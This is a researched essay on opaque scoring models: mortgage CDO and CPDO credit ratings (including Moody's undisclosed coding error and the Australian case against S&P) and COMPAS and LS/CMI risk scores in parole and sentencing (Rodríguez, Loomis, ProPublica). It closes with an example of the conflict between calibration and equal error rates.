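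Their own simple copula simulation tracked the agency's model well, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between the AAA share in the agency's model and the final AAA share was only 0.49. Analysts had increased the AAA share in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment, including reductions, added 12.1% of the CDO to the AAA tranche. They made the largest increases where the model gave the smallest AAA shares, raising the share from 42.6% to 69.4% for the lowest fifth of CDOs. For the highest fifth, they added almost nothing to a share of about 85%. As a result, quite different CDOs had AAA tranches of similar size.

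Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments were not explained by the good reasons analysts can have for overriding a model, such as an experienced manager or an insurer behind the CDO, which a formula does not capture well. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades up to July 2009, the opposite of what one would expect if the analysts had known something useful that the model left out.

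The agency also relaxed its standard. In the published version of their paper, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met the agency's limit on default risk for AA but not for AAA. Given both the adjustments and the looser limit, the average AAA tranche had the protection appropriate to BBB. In their 2009 draft, they estimated that the 916 CDOs were overvalued by about $86 billion in total as a result.

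These results come from one agency and do not show what the analysts were thinking. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had examined more than two million emails from the agencies and found only a few embarrassing ones. In one, an analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and joked that the firm would rate a deal even if cows had put it together.

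Commercial pressure is a more likely cause than fraud, although the evidence on how it worked is mixed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that sellers shopped for the most generous agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found, by contrast, that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that agencies raised ratings above what their models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. On this account, the agencies loosened their standards to match each other, so a second rating gave investors little extra protection.

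The incentives differed even within an agency. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the department that issued ratings with the department that monitored the same CDOs afterwards. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs it treated most favourably were more likely to be downgraded later, so the monitoring department's less favourable assumptions were a useful warning.

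### Falling house prices

The agencies argued in their defence that nobody could have foreseen what happened. Sharma told Congress that virtually no one, from homeowners to regulators, had anticipated it. If so, the failure was mainly one of forecasting, and better mathematics or stricter analysts would have helped only slightly.

The defence is partly right, because the agencies' loan records did not include a deep national fall in house prices. But Griffin and Tang cite research by Demyanyk and Van Hemert which concluded that the quality of subprime loans had also been falling for six years before the crisis. A lender that immediately sells a mortgage on has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay.

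Some people did recognize the risks before the crisis. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 1992 that banks were ignoring correlation and the possibility that prices would fall. By 2005 AIG had seen signs that lending standards were slipping and had decided to stop insuring new CDOs that contained subprime mortgages. Donnelly and Embrechts say that risk managers who questioned whether house prices could only go up were told they did not understand. Griffin and Tang also cite an estimate that an index of companies' credit should lose 35% once in 763 years, based on its prices from 2003 to 2005. In their view, anyone who blames the whole crisis on bad luck has to believe that such a rare event happened. This argument is weak because the estimate concerned companies rather than mortgages, and the prices behind it could have been wrong.

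These faults could all operate at once. The losses required a fall in house prices, but because the models assumed low correlation, a single national fall could break through the protection that spreading risk was supposed to provide. Analysts also enlarged the AAA tranches, which left less of a cushion below them. The copula's weak tails made the ratings worse, but a better copula would probably also have produced bad ratings when combined with a correlation suited to corporate debt and adjustments this large.

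### How much secrecy contributed

The copula's main weakness was public well before the crash. The first mathematical proof dates from 1960, and Embrechts mentioned the weakness in a New York talk in 1999 and again in a 2002 paper. S&P's software was also available, so secrecy explains very little of the formula's part in the failure.

Banks that arranged CDOs could run the agency's software and see what AAA share the model would allow, but buyers saw a AAA grade and could not tell that analysts had raised that share well above the model's result. An agency could easily have fixed this by printing the model's result next to the final one. A pension fund that read "model 43%, final 69%" would at least have known to ask about the difference. Buyers could not see the looser default limit either.

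Complexity was a further barrier because some CDOs held tranches of other CDOs. Donnelly and Embrechts estimate that the contracts behind a CDO with 150 such tranches would run to about 22,500 pages, which no buyer was going to read. Disclosure would have helped only investors with the time and motive to use it.

### The coding error at Moody's

A clearer case of a hidden model error involved corporate debt rather than mortgages. In the summer of 2006 the Dutch bank ABN Amro arranged the first constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). It paid two percentage points a year above the rate at which banks lent to each other, and S&P rated it AAA. Ordinary AAA corporate debt paid barely more than that rate.

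Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, explain how it worked. Investors put in, say, $100 million, which the CPDO kept as cash. It then sold credit default swaps on two indices of investment-grade companies, one North American and one European, for up to 15 times that sum, or $1.5 billion. The premiums paid for the high interest. If the CPDO fell behind, it increased its bet, according to a formula of this type:

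**Leverage = multiplier × (present value of future payments − value of assets) / (index premium × remaining years)**

The multiplier is a fixed number, and a cap limits the result. If the assets grew large enough to cover all future payments, the CPDO stopped betting and held cash. If they fell to about 10% of the original investment, it closed and the investors lost nearly everything. A rise of only half a percentage point a year in the price of five-year default insurance costs the seller roughly 2.5% of the amount insured, or about $37 million on $1.5 billion.

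The strategy depended on insurance premiums returning to normal after a rise, as they usually had. A model of CPDOs therefore had to estimate how far premiums might climb before falling back.

Moody's had no model for constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs) and built one in 2006. That September it gave one CPDO's notes its top grade, Aaa, and by the end of the year it had rated the notes of eleven more. In January 2007 an American investment bank was developing its own CPDO, and its model gave different results from Moody's. A Moody's analyst in New York traced the difference to a coding error in the Moody's model. According to the SEC (2010), the error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve CPDOs, whose notes had a combined face value of just under $1 billion.

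The committee responsible for the ratings met in France and Britain. On 24 January one of its members emailed the chair about the risk to Moody's reputation. The member was inclined to choose gentler assumptions and avoid giving even "a hint that the model has a bug". Moody's corrected the code on 12 February but did not change the existing ratings. On 27 April the committee voted against downgrading them. The notes were performing well, so it could not have justified a downgrade without announcing the error. Members also worried about bad publicity in Europe, investors who had relied on the ratings, and confirming a competitor's criticism of them.

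Moody's had ruled this out in its written principles, under which it would not hold back a rating decision because of the possible effect on itself, an issuer or an investor. In June 2007 Moody's included those principles in its application to register with the SEC, and the executive who certified the application did not know what the committee had done. When the committee began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, it cited market turbulence and did not mention the code.

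The *Financial Times* revealed the error on 20 May 2008. Moody's had begun an internal investigation when the newspaper's reporters contacted it, and in July it admitted that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors. It dismissed the group managing director and two team managing directors. The SEC published a critical report but brought no fraud case, because it was unsure whether American law covered decisions made in Europe about notes sold in Europe. Congress had just extended the courts' jurisdiction over such conduct and required rating agencies to maintain internal controls over their methods.

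Secrecy did damage here, most of all because Moody's hid the discovery of the bug. An outside bank exposed the bug by running its own model and comparing results, which is a strong argument for letting others recalculate a score. Investors had no such comparison, and they held notes for more than a year after Moody's knew that the original ratings were too high.

### Were the models sound without the bug?

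The ratings were still unreliable after Moody's corrected the code. In March 2007, it gave Aaa to a CPDO from UBS that bet only on financial companies. That grade required a modelled chance of default within a year below 1 in 250,000. The CPDO collapsed that November. Gordy and Willemann cite a *Financial Times* report that Moody's had made two other changes to the method while fixing the bug, and that these offset the correction and kept new CPDOs at Aaa.

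Gordy, who worked at the Federal Reserve Board, and Willemann, who worked at Barclays Capital, asked what probability the models would have assigned to the premiums that insurance against company defaults actually reached. For S&P, they started on 20 March 2007, when the average premium on the two indices was 0.316% a year.

| Period from 20 March 2007 | Result in S&P's model | Actual premium |
|---|---|---|
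| Six months | Far less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding 0.70% | 0.732% on 30 July 2007 |
| One year | Never above 1.02% in 10 million simulations | 1.445% on 20 February 2008 |

S&P had assumed that premiums would fluctuate by about 25% a year. Gordy and Willemann found that about 35% would have fitted better even in the calm years from 2004 to mid-2007, and that even with this figure the model would have produced too few very large movements. Moody's model was more elaborate but did no better. In 20 million simulations, there was no case in which premiums for companies rated Aa, A and Baa all reached their November 2007 levels within eight months. Gordy and Willemann tried removing a cap on volatility that Moody's had reportedly added, raising the correlations and slowing the return to normal, but still found no such case.

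They acknowledge the advantage of hindsight, and it would be unfair to expect a model from 2006 to predict the panic of late 2008. But insurance prices in late 2007 were much less unusual. Insurance on companies rated Baa had cost 2.36% a year in October 2002, about three times the 0.75% it cost in November 2007, so the data for a more cautious estimate already existed.

Fitch and the Canadian agency DBRS, which had not rated the first CPDOs, published reports attacking the AAA grade. Fitch concluded that the notes did not deserve even AA, and DBRS thought BBB was as easy to justify as AAA. Investors could work out a CPDO's current value every day, because it held only cash and widely traded contracts, but forecasting its value was hard. Gordy and Willemann simulated a CPDO very like ABN Amro's first and found that its value fell from a peak of 107.5 in June 2007 to about 14 in March 2008,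 recovered to 83 by May and reached the point of collapse in November. On 10 March 2008, when the simulated value was 14.3, S&P still rated the real notes BBB−, the lowest investment grade.

### The Australian judgments

In late 2006 a group of local councils in New South Wales bought ABN Amro CPDOs, sold under the name "Rembrandt notes", from Local Government Financial Services. S&P had rated the notes AAA. Douglas-Henry, Saunders and Hans (2012) count thirteen councils and put their estimated losses at A$30 million, while Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) gives the number of councils as twelve. The councils sued S&P, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services.

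On 5 November 2012 Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against all three. She held that S&P had been negligent and had misled investors. According to the court's summary, this was probably the first such judgment against a rating agency. S&P appealed, and in June 2014 three judges unanimously upheld the finding against it.

The court recognised that an agency must take reasonable care when it forms a rating and have reasonable grounds for it, according to *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia*. The AAA rating alone could not show whether those grounds were reasonable, so the court had to examine the model, including where its inputs came from and what S&P had done to check them. It found that S&P had based the rating on inputs from ABN Amro, the bank selling the product, without checking them itself. HFW reports that Jagot thought a reasonable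 agency would have assessed them independently.

S&P could not blame the loss on the wider crisis. Jagot did not accept that the global financial crisis was "the real, essential or effective cause" of the loss, according to extracts in North Coast Voices' *In which Standard & Poors, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services* (2012). This fits Gordy and Willemann's finding that even the premiums of 2007 were almost impossible under the model.

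Mondaq's article on the appeal reports that some potential investors had asked why S&P's model left out certain risks. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* reports the appeal court's remark that the councils' officers, by contrast, "could never have asked the right questions". Access to the formula would have made little difference to buyers like these. They needed someone competent to check it for them, and the AAA rating led them to believe that S&P had.

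CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that investors who can assess a risk themselves, or pay for advice, would find it much harder to establish such a duty. That would make the ruling harder to use for large banks and for many of the institutions with the largest losses on mortgage CDOs. In the United States, S&P in 2015 and Moody's in 2017 settled claims by federal and state authorities over their ratings of mortgage securities, so those claims never led to a trial judgment on the models.

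## A parole denial and one wrong answer on a COMPAS form, 2016 and 2017

The councils that lost money on the Rembrandt notes could sue the agency that rated the notes, and a judge examined its model. A prisoner with a bad risk score has far fewer ways to challenge it. In New York, someone serving a sentence such as "25 years to life" can ask for parole (release under supervision) after the minimum term. Two or three state parole board commissioners interview the prisoner and decide. About 10,000 people a year go before the board, and it released 40% of them in 2019, according to *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (2021), a study by Heller, Green and colleagues for the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy organisation.

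State law requires the commissioners to consider whether the prisoner would probably obey the law after release, whether release is compatible with the welfare of society, and whether release would make the crime seem so trivial that it undermined respect for the law. A risk score can help with the first question and perhaps the second, but it has no bearing on the third. The commissioners must also consider the prisoner's record, release plans, and statements from victims and prosecutors. The law does not specify how much weight to give any of these factors.

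The legislature amended the parole law in 2011. According to *Administrative Appeal Brief* (2019), a New York court later said the purpose was to shift the board's attention from the severity of the crime to whether the prisoner was rehabilitated and ready for release. Drew, Ross-Tiggett and Rayner wrote the brief for a man whom the board had refused five times and whose file contained COMPAS reports from 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018. If the court was right about the law's purpose, a score for present risk should have helped people with an old, serious crime and a good record since.

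### What the re-entry form contains

The version of COMPAS that New York uses for parole produces twelve scores, each on a scale of one to ten.

| Subject | Scales |
|---|---|
| Behaviour after release | Felony violence, arrest, absconding (failing to report to a parole officer) |
| Past conduct | Criminal involvement, history of violence, prison misconduct |
| Attitudes and circumstances | Substance abuse, negative social cognitions, low self-efficacy or optimism, low family support, finances, employment expectations |

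A prison employee called an offender rehabilitation coordinator completes the assessment, with some answers supplied by the prisoner. The evaluator's own answers include facts from the file as well as opinions and forecasts. Drew and colleagues describe a 2018 form with questions about whether the person is at risk of substance abuse problems and whether he will have financial problems after release. Their client had said that money would not be a problem and that he could support himself legally, but the evaluator ticked "yes" for financial problems.

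Before his interview, the prison department gave this man a copy of the report with parts blacked out, including the answers about work and money. One hidden answer was that he had no employment plan, although his parole file contained a job offer and commitments from three other places to interview him. His lawyers received the complete report only when they were preparing to appeal the board's denial.

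Northpointe, the owner of COMPAS, had no part in those redactions. The state has also withheld from prisoners its own guidance to commissioners. New York Focus' *Demystifying the New York Parole Board's Murky Decisions* (2023) describes a dispute of more than five years in which the department resisted releasing documents that included hypothetical decisions and sample language. Campaigners wanted them so that prisoners could learn how the board reasons and prepare a better case. A prisoner could therefore be unable to find out how the company calculated his score or how the state told commissioners to do their work.

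### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Most of what is publicly known about Glenn Rodríguez's case comes from Rebecca Wexler, who told his story in the Washington Monthly. She was a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City when he wrote to her in January 2017. Rodríguez was sixteen when police arrested him over an armed robbery of a car dealership in which an employee died, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder. Twenty-six years later he was in Eastern Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison where he had asked to move so he could take college classes. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans for four and a half years and volunteered with a youth programme for eleven years. He had no disciplinary infractions in the previous decade, and he had a job and a place to live waiting for him.

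In July 2016 the board refused to release him. The panel wrote that his release was "not compatible with the welfare of society" and listed his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct" as a significant concern.

New York's form has two inputs for misconduct in prison: the official disciplinary record and the evaluator's answer to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez's evaluator ticked "yes". The question has no time limit and does not define "notable", so two evaluators could disagree about a man with an infraction from his twenties. But "yes" is hard to defend after ten years without an infraction, and prison staff later agreed that the answer should change.

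Rodríguez knew the answer was wrong but not how much it affected his score. After so many years in prison, he knew men with similar backgrounds who were willing to show him their COMPAS results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When the prison reassessed another man, it changed only his answer to that question, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1. Rodríguez also saw that some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no".

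The reassessment was almost exactly a standard test for a model whose formula is hidden, in which one input is changed and the others are held fixed. The evidence is otherwise thin. The fall from 8 to 1 happened to one man, the public learned of it through Rodríguez's description, and an answer's effect in such a model can depend on the other answers. Still, if changing one answer moved the score by seven points out of a possible nine, that answer must count heavily.

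He complained in writing to a supervisor at Eastern. In September 2016 the rehabilitation coordinator replied that the answer "should be changed" and that the prison needed to make sure the original assessment was not used at his next hearing. Nobody reassessed him. He wrote to lawyers and filed a complaint with the prison's grievance committee, but the score did not change.

In January 2017 he went before the board again with the same high score and told the commissioners that it did not represent who he was. They first questioned him in uncomfortable detail about the robbery. Then one of them said that he had been 16 at the time, was now 43, and could still rebuild his life. The board granted parole, and he left prison in mid-May.

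### What the trade secret hid

Rodríguez could see the wrong answer, which was an input error, but he could not see the weight of each answer or the formula that combined them, because Northpointe kept these as a trade secret. A wrong answer does not always do harm. The man in the 2018 appeal scored low for financial and employment problems even though his form contained unfavourable answers on both subjects. A prisoner who cannot tell a harmless mistake from a serious one does not know which to contest, and an official has little reason to spend time on any of them.

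The same man's substance abuse score was 9 in 2012, 7 in 2014, 9 in 2016 and 7 in 2018. Someone with the formula could have explained the changes in a few minutes, but outsiders could only compare his answers. Drew and colleagues argued that these had barely changed and that he had thirty years of clean urine tests. They did find that the answer about whether he had been drunk or high when he committed his crimes was "unsure" on every form except the one from 2014, which correctly recorded that he had not been. That could explain the lower score in 2014 but not the one in 2018, when the answer was "unsure" again.

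If COMPAS had used a published points table, Rodríguez could have attached a corrected calculation to his first complaint. Instead, he had to rely on other prisoners' trust, and on the luck that the prison had reassessed one of them. The commissioners could not see the weights either, so they had no easy way to tell that a number they treated as a significant concern depended largely on one employee's opinion.

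The score stayed wrong after September because of an administrative failure, not secrecy. Wexler's two accounts of secrecy's role differ. In The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), which Rudin cites for wrongful denials of parole, she writes that without the weights Rodríguez could not explain the effect of the error or persuade anyone to correct it. Her longer article for the Washington Monthly describes him doing both, up to the written promise. By then the prison had acknowledged the mistake, and it had about four months to tick a different box and run the program again, which did not require Northpointe's formula. The same staff might also have left the error uncorrected in an interpretable model.

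The form's design is partly to blame. The official record already covered discipline, and question 19 asked for the evaluator's opinion on the same subject without defining the standard. If that opinion can outweigh ten years of records, the model is flawed even when every evaluator answers honestly. Wexler points out that the record can reflect guards who single out certain prisoners, so dropping the question would not make the score neutral. But a prisoner can dispute the particular incidents in a record one by one, which he cannot do with a general impression.

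Another problem was that the panel used a score for misconduct in prison, although COMPAS has separate scales for arrest and violence after release. Behaviour in prison may help predict behaviour after release, but a commissioner worried about public safety had more direct scores to look at. Wexler does not give Rodríguez's results on those scales. She writes that the computer system ranked him "high risk", which most readers would take to mean a high risk of new crimes.

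The score did not bind the board, which could have overridden it in July and did so in January, when the commissioners released him with the score unchanged. But it gave the July panel an objective-looking reason to cite in its denial. If that panel would otherwise have released him, the mistake kept him in prison for about six more months, the time between the two hearings. It is uncertain whether the panel would have done so, because New York's commissioners often deny parole to people with low scores.

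### Low scores and denials

Heller and colleagues read 168 transcripts of New York parole interviews, all of which ended in denial, and recorded the COMPAS scores mentioned in them.

| Scale | Low | Medium | High | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and arrest | 85% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| Absconding | 79% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| History of violence | 48% | 15% | 12% | 25% |
| Prison misconduct | 49% | 2% | 24% | 25% |
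| Substance misuse after release | 43% | 10% | 18% | 29% |
| Lack of family support | 57% | 2% | 2% | 40% |

Almost nobody in this group had a high score for violence or arrest, but 24% had a high score for prison misconduct. Another 49% had a low misconduct score, and hardly any were in between. One would expect this odd split if a single yes-or-no answer could move a score from one end of the scale to the other, as it apparently did in the reassessment that Rodríguez described. The split does not prove this, since commissioners may be more inclined to mention a high score than a middling one.

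The commissioners gave the original crime as their only reason in 60% of the denials, public safety as their only reason in 10%, and both in the remaining 30%. Only 3% of the denials that cited public safety involved a high score for violence and arrest, and none involved a high score for absconding. In these cases, the commissioners overrode scores that favoured the prisoner.

The sample has serious limits. The transcripts came from the Parole Preparation Project, which helps prisoners apply for release, and they cover 122 people, all serving life sentences. Crimes that carry a life sentence are the most likely to influence a commissioner. The transcripts date from 2009 to 2021, a period in which the rules changed, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *New York State's Parole System Is Broken* (2022). A study of denials alone also cannot show whether low scores help, because it leaves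 out the people they helped most, who were released. The board released 296 of the 662 people with interviews scheduled in October 2025, or 45%, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Trends in New York Parole Release Rates*.

Since 2017, New York's regulations have required the board to be guided by the scores. If the board departs from the scores to deny release, it must name the scale it departed from and give a reason specific to that prisoner. Heller and colleagues found that commissioners mostly complied, but often gave reasons that had little to do with risk. One panel wrote that low scores had to be "weighed against the magnitude of your crime", and another mentioned a prisoner's inflated self-opinion.

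The rule would have done little to help Glenn Rodríguez. It requires the board to explain its decision when it denies parole despite a favourable score. A panel that relies on an unfavourable score does not have to give this explanation, even if the score is wrong, so the rule gives the least protection to prisoners whose scores are too high by mistake.

The man whom Drew and colleagues represented, by contrast, scored low on eleven of the twelve scales, with the lowest possible score for felony violence, arrest and absconding. He had killed a police officer and had served 38 years of a sentence of 31 years to life. In November 2018 two of the three commissioners refused him parole, citing the magnitude of the crime, although the panel accepted that his remorse was genuine. His lawyers argued that the regulation required the board to name each of the eleven scales it had departed from and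 explain why.

Such arguments sometimes succeed. In November 2020 the board denied parole to another prisoner, Adolfo Rodriguez, who was serving 25 years to life for murder. He appealed, arguing that the board had not considered his COMPAS scores or had departed from them, and commissioners reversed the decision ten months later, in September 2021 (New York State Board of Parole, *Administrative Appeal Decision*, 2021). Heller and colleagues report that only about 11% of denials are overturned on appeal, and a prisoner who later wins in court gets a new interview, not release.

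A prisoner can also ask a court to correct the form. New York Appellate Digest's *References to Deviate Behavior and Use of Force* summarises a case in which a man objected to statements in his COMPAS assessment that his offences did not support. An appeals court ruled that a lower court should not have dismissed his petition. This route suits a prisoner with a plain factual error and plenty of time. Staff had already admitted the error in Glenn Rodríguez's case, but his hearing was only four months away.

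### Jose Rodriguez and the LS/CMI in Massachusetts

A Massachusetts case gave the state's highest court an opportunity to consider a secret parole score. Jose Rodriguez raped a university student in 1976, when he was sixteen. His first conviction was overturned on appeal because of errors at trial. He left prison on bail, fled to California and lived there as a fugitive for seven years, during which he was convicted of two more sexual offences. A second trial in Massachusetts ended in a life sentence with the possibility of parole. The parole board heard his fourth request in 2019 and refused it.

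The board had considered a score from the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), which Massachusetts has licensed from Multi-Health Systems since 2013. Winters and Fitzgerald, in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center*, explain that an evaluator can give points for each of 54 factors, and more points mean a higher risk. They wrote the brief for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaigning group that supported Rodriguez's appeal.

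Their complaint about opacity went further than the one about COMPAS in New York. Prisoners in Massachusetts received only a heavily redacted scoresheet, and neither they nor the public could obtain a blank one or the guide to scoring it. Rodriguez's lawyer pointed out that his summary put "High" beside a remark that he stayed away from inmates who were trouble. He had no way to learn why that should count against him. She also objected that an evaluator could override the calculated risk level without the prisoner finding out.

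Winters and Fitzgerald also doubted that the score was accurate for people like him. The developers had used a sample of about 160,000 offenders, about 100,000 of them Canadian. People sentenced to life as juveniles are usually much older than other prisoners when they apply for parole, and older people reoffend less. A related tool treats marital status as a strong predictor, but studies suggest that it is not one for juvenile offenders. An expert witness had told the board that Rodriguez was no longer a significant risk for sexual offences, largely because of his age. These are reasons to suspect a model error, but Winters and Fitzgerald had to rely partly on documents from other states because they could not obtain the Massachusetts ones.

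After the hearing in March 2022, EPIC (2022) reported that Justice Wendlandt had questioned the board's lawyer about issues from EPIC's brief. The court did not rule on those issues. In *Jose Rodriguez vs. Massachusetts Parole Board*, Chief Justice Budd (2022) wrote that the court's only task was to check whether the board had considered how Rodriguez's youth contributed to his crime and whether he had changed since. The board had noted that other children bullied him, that he had given little thought to consequences, and that he had completed a treatment programme. The court found this sufficient and upheld the parole denial in September 2022.

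The objection to the LS/CMI fell outside this review, so the court did not decide whether the tool suited juvenile offenders or whether a prisoner should see the full scoresheet. It repeated its earlier view that Massachusetts prisoners have no federal right to due process in parole applications, and it left open whether they have one under the state constitution. The court did not approve secret scores, but the case is also weak evidence that one did harm, because the opinion does not include Rodriguez's score and the board's stated reasons were his other offences and his slow progress in treatment.

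Budd thought the board's written explanation met the legal minimum "if only barely". She also ruled that a person sentenced to life as a juvenile may get court review of only one parole denial, and Rodriguez had now had his one review.

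## Courts and researchers try to see inside COMPAS, 2016 to 2026

In July 2016, the same month New York's parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on whether judges may use COMPAS scores in sentencing. The case looked like a good opportunity to get the formula disclosed, because defendants have procedural rights at sentencing that may not apply to routine decisions inside a prison system.

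### The sentence in *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them. The judge also received a presentence report with COMPAS bar charts that rated Loomis high on all three risk scales: before trial, for any new crime, and for violence.

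The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment tools, and called Loomis an "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

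Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had violated his right to due process. He mainly objected that he could not check its accuracy, because Northpointe would not disclose how it weighed his answers. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, replied for the court that Loomis had seen everything the judge had. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including his twelve earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. She also cited Northpointe's guide for users, according to which the risk scores depend largely on criminal history.

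Loomis also objected that the score described a group and not him. Bradley partly agreed. She quoted Wisconsin's corrections department as saying that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never committed a violent offence. But she thought a judge who weighed the score alongside other evidence would still be sentencing the individual.

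Loomis's last objection was to the use of gender, and the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it. He believed that the formula treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Bradley held that using gender made the scores more accurate, but she did not decide which account was right. Her general point is reasonable, since men reoffend more often than women, but nobody in the courtroom could check whether COMPAS adjusted for this correctly.

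The court upheld the sentence without dissent. Judges in Wisconsin may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by the vendor, equivant, presents the ruling as an endorsement of COMPAS in sentencing, although it quotes the condition "if used properly".

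Loomis's judge had said at a later hearing that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Bradley accepted this. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had not mentioned the score. The case is therefore weak evidence that a secret score lengthened anyone's time in prison. The judge's assurance is also weak evidence, because he gave it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and he had originally listed the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation.

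Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. In their *Brief in Opposition*, Schimel and Tseytlin (2017) argued on Wisconsin's behalf that the Court should decline. They framed the question as whether a judge may consider a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it, which makes the score's role sound harmless. The Court declined to hear the case in 2017, leaving the Wisconsin ruling in place.

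### Why a warning does not test a score

Bradley's remedy for the secrecy was a written notice. Every presentence report in Wisconsin that contains a COMPAS score must now inform the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked its ownership of COMPAS to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
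- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it against Wisconsin's population. Users must keep monitoring and updating such tools.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

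These are good reasons to trust a score less, but a judge can't use them to work out how wrong it might be. Suppose two defendants each score 8, one because of a clerk's mistake and the other correctly. Both reports carry the same notice. Like Rodríguez, the first defendant may spot the mistake without knowing how much it affected his score.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote the law professor Brandon Garrett's observation that a judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. They add that a judge who does not know how many points a defendant received for his age or record cannot weigh a new factor, such as a drug treatment programme, on the same scale.

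A judge who uses a COMPAS score may also count the same facts twice. Loomis's judge said the score reinforced what he had already concluded from the offences and the record. If COMPAS depends largely on criminal history, as the court understood from Northpointe's guide, much of that reinforcement came from facts the judge had already considered. If he had seen the weights, he could have worked out how much the score added.

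Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined Bradley's opinion but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson thought this was a mistake, especially as the majority cited the company's publications. She would also have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record before using it.

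The research available to the justices was mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison department could not recommend COMPAS for use on individuals. In the department's 2010 study, the general risk scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 on a measure of predictive accuracy, but the violence scale did not. A New York study found the general scale 71% accurate. Wisconsin had adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 but had not yet completed a study of its own.

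### ProPublica's study of Broward County

Seven weeks before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica had published one of the studies behind the warning about minority offenders. Its reporters obtained records of about 10,000 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared their COMPAS scores with their later arrests. They looked at two kinds of mistake: false positives (people labelled high-risk who were not arrested again) and false negatives (people labelled low-risk who were).

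They found that black defendants were "far more likely" than white defendants to be false positives, and that white defendants were more likely to be false negatives. They also fitted a statistical model and found that race was still linked to the score after they allowed for age, sex and criminal history.

Northpointe disputed the findings in a 2016 reply by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. They defended the scores on the ground of "predictive parity", meaning that a high score should carry the same chance of a new arrest for black and white defendants. A score is calibrated if each level corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. An imperfect score usually cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups, though both seem like basic requirements of fairness.

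This invented example has two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 will be arrested again, and in group B, 40 will. The score is calibrated because in both groups, 60% of people labelled high-risk and 20% of people labelled low-risk are arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Labelled high-risk | 75 | 50 |
| High-risk and arrested again | 45 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
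| Labelled low-risk | 25 | 50 |
| Low-risk and arrested again | 5 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 = 60% | 20 of 60 = 33% |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 = 10% | 10 of 40 = 25% |

A judge can interpret "high-risk" the same way for both groups. But among people who will never be arrested again, those in group A are nearly twice as likely to get that label as those in group B.

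Suppose an official wanted to reduce group A's false positive rate to 33%. If the score gives no further information about the 75 people in that group labelled high-risk, the official would have to relabel about 33 of them as low-risk, and about 20 of those 33 would be arrested again. People labelled low-risk would then have a 43% chance of being arrested again in group A and a 20% chance in group B, so the score would no longer be calibrated.

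The conflict follows from the definitions:

**False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)**

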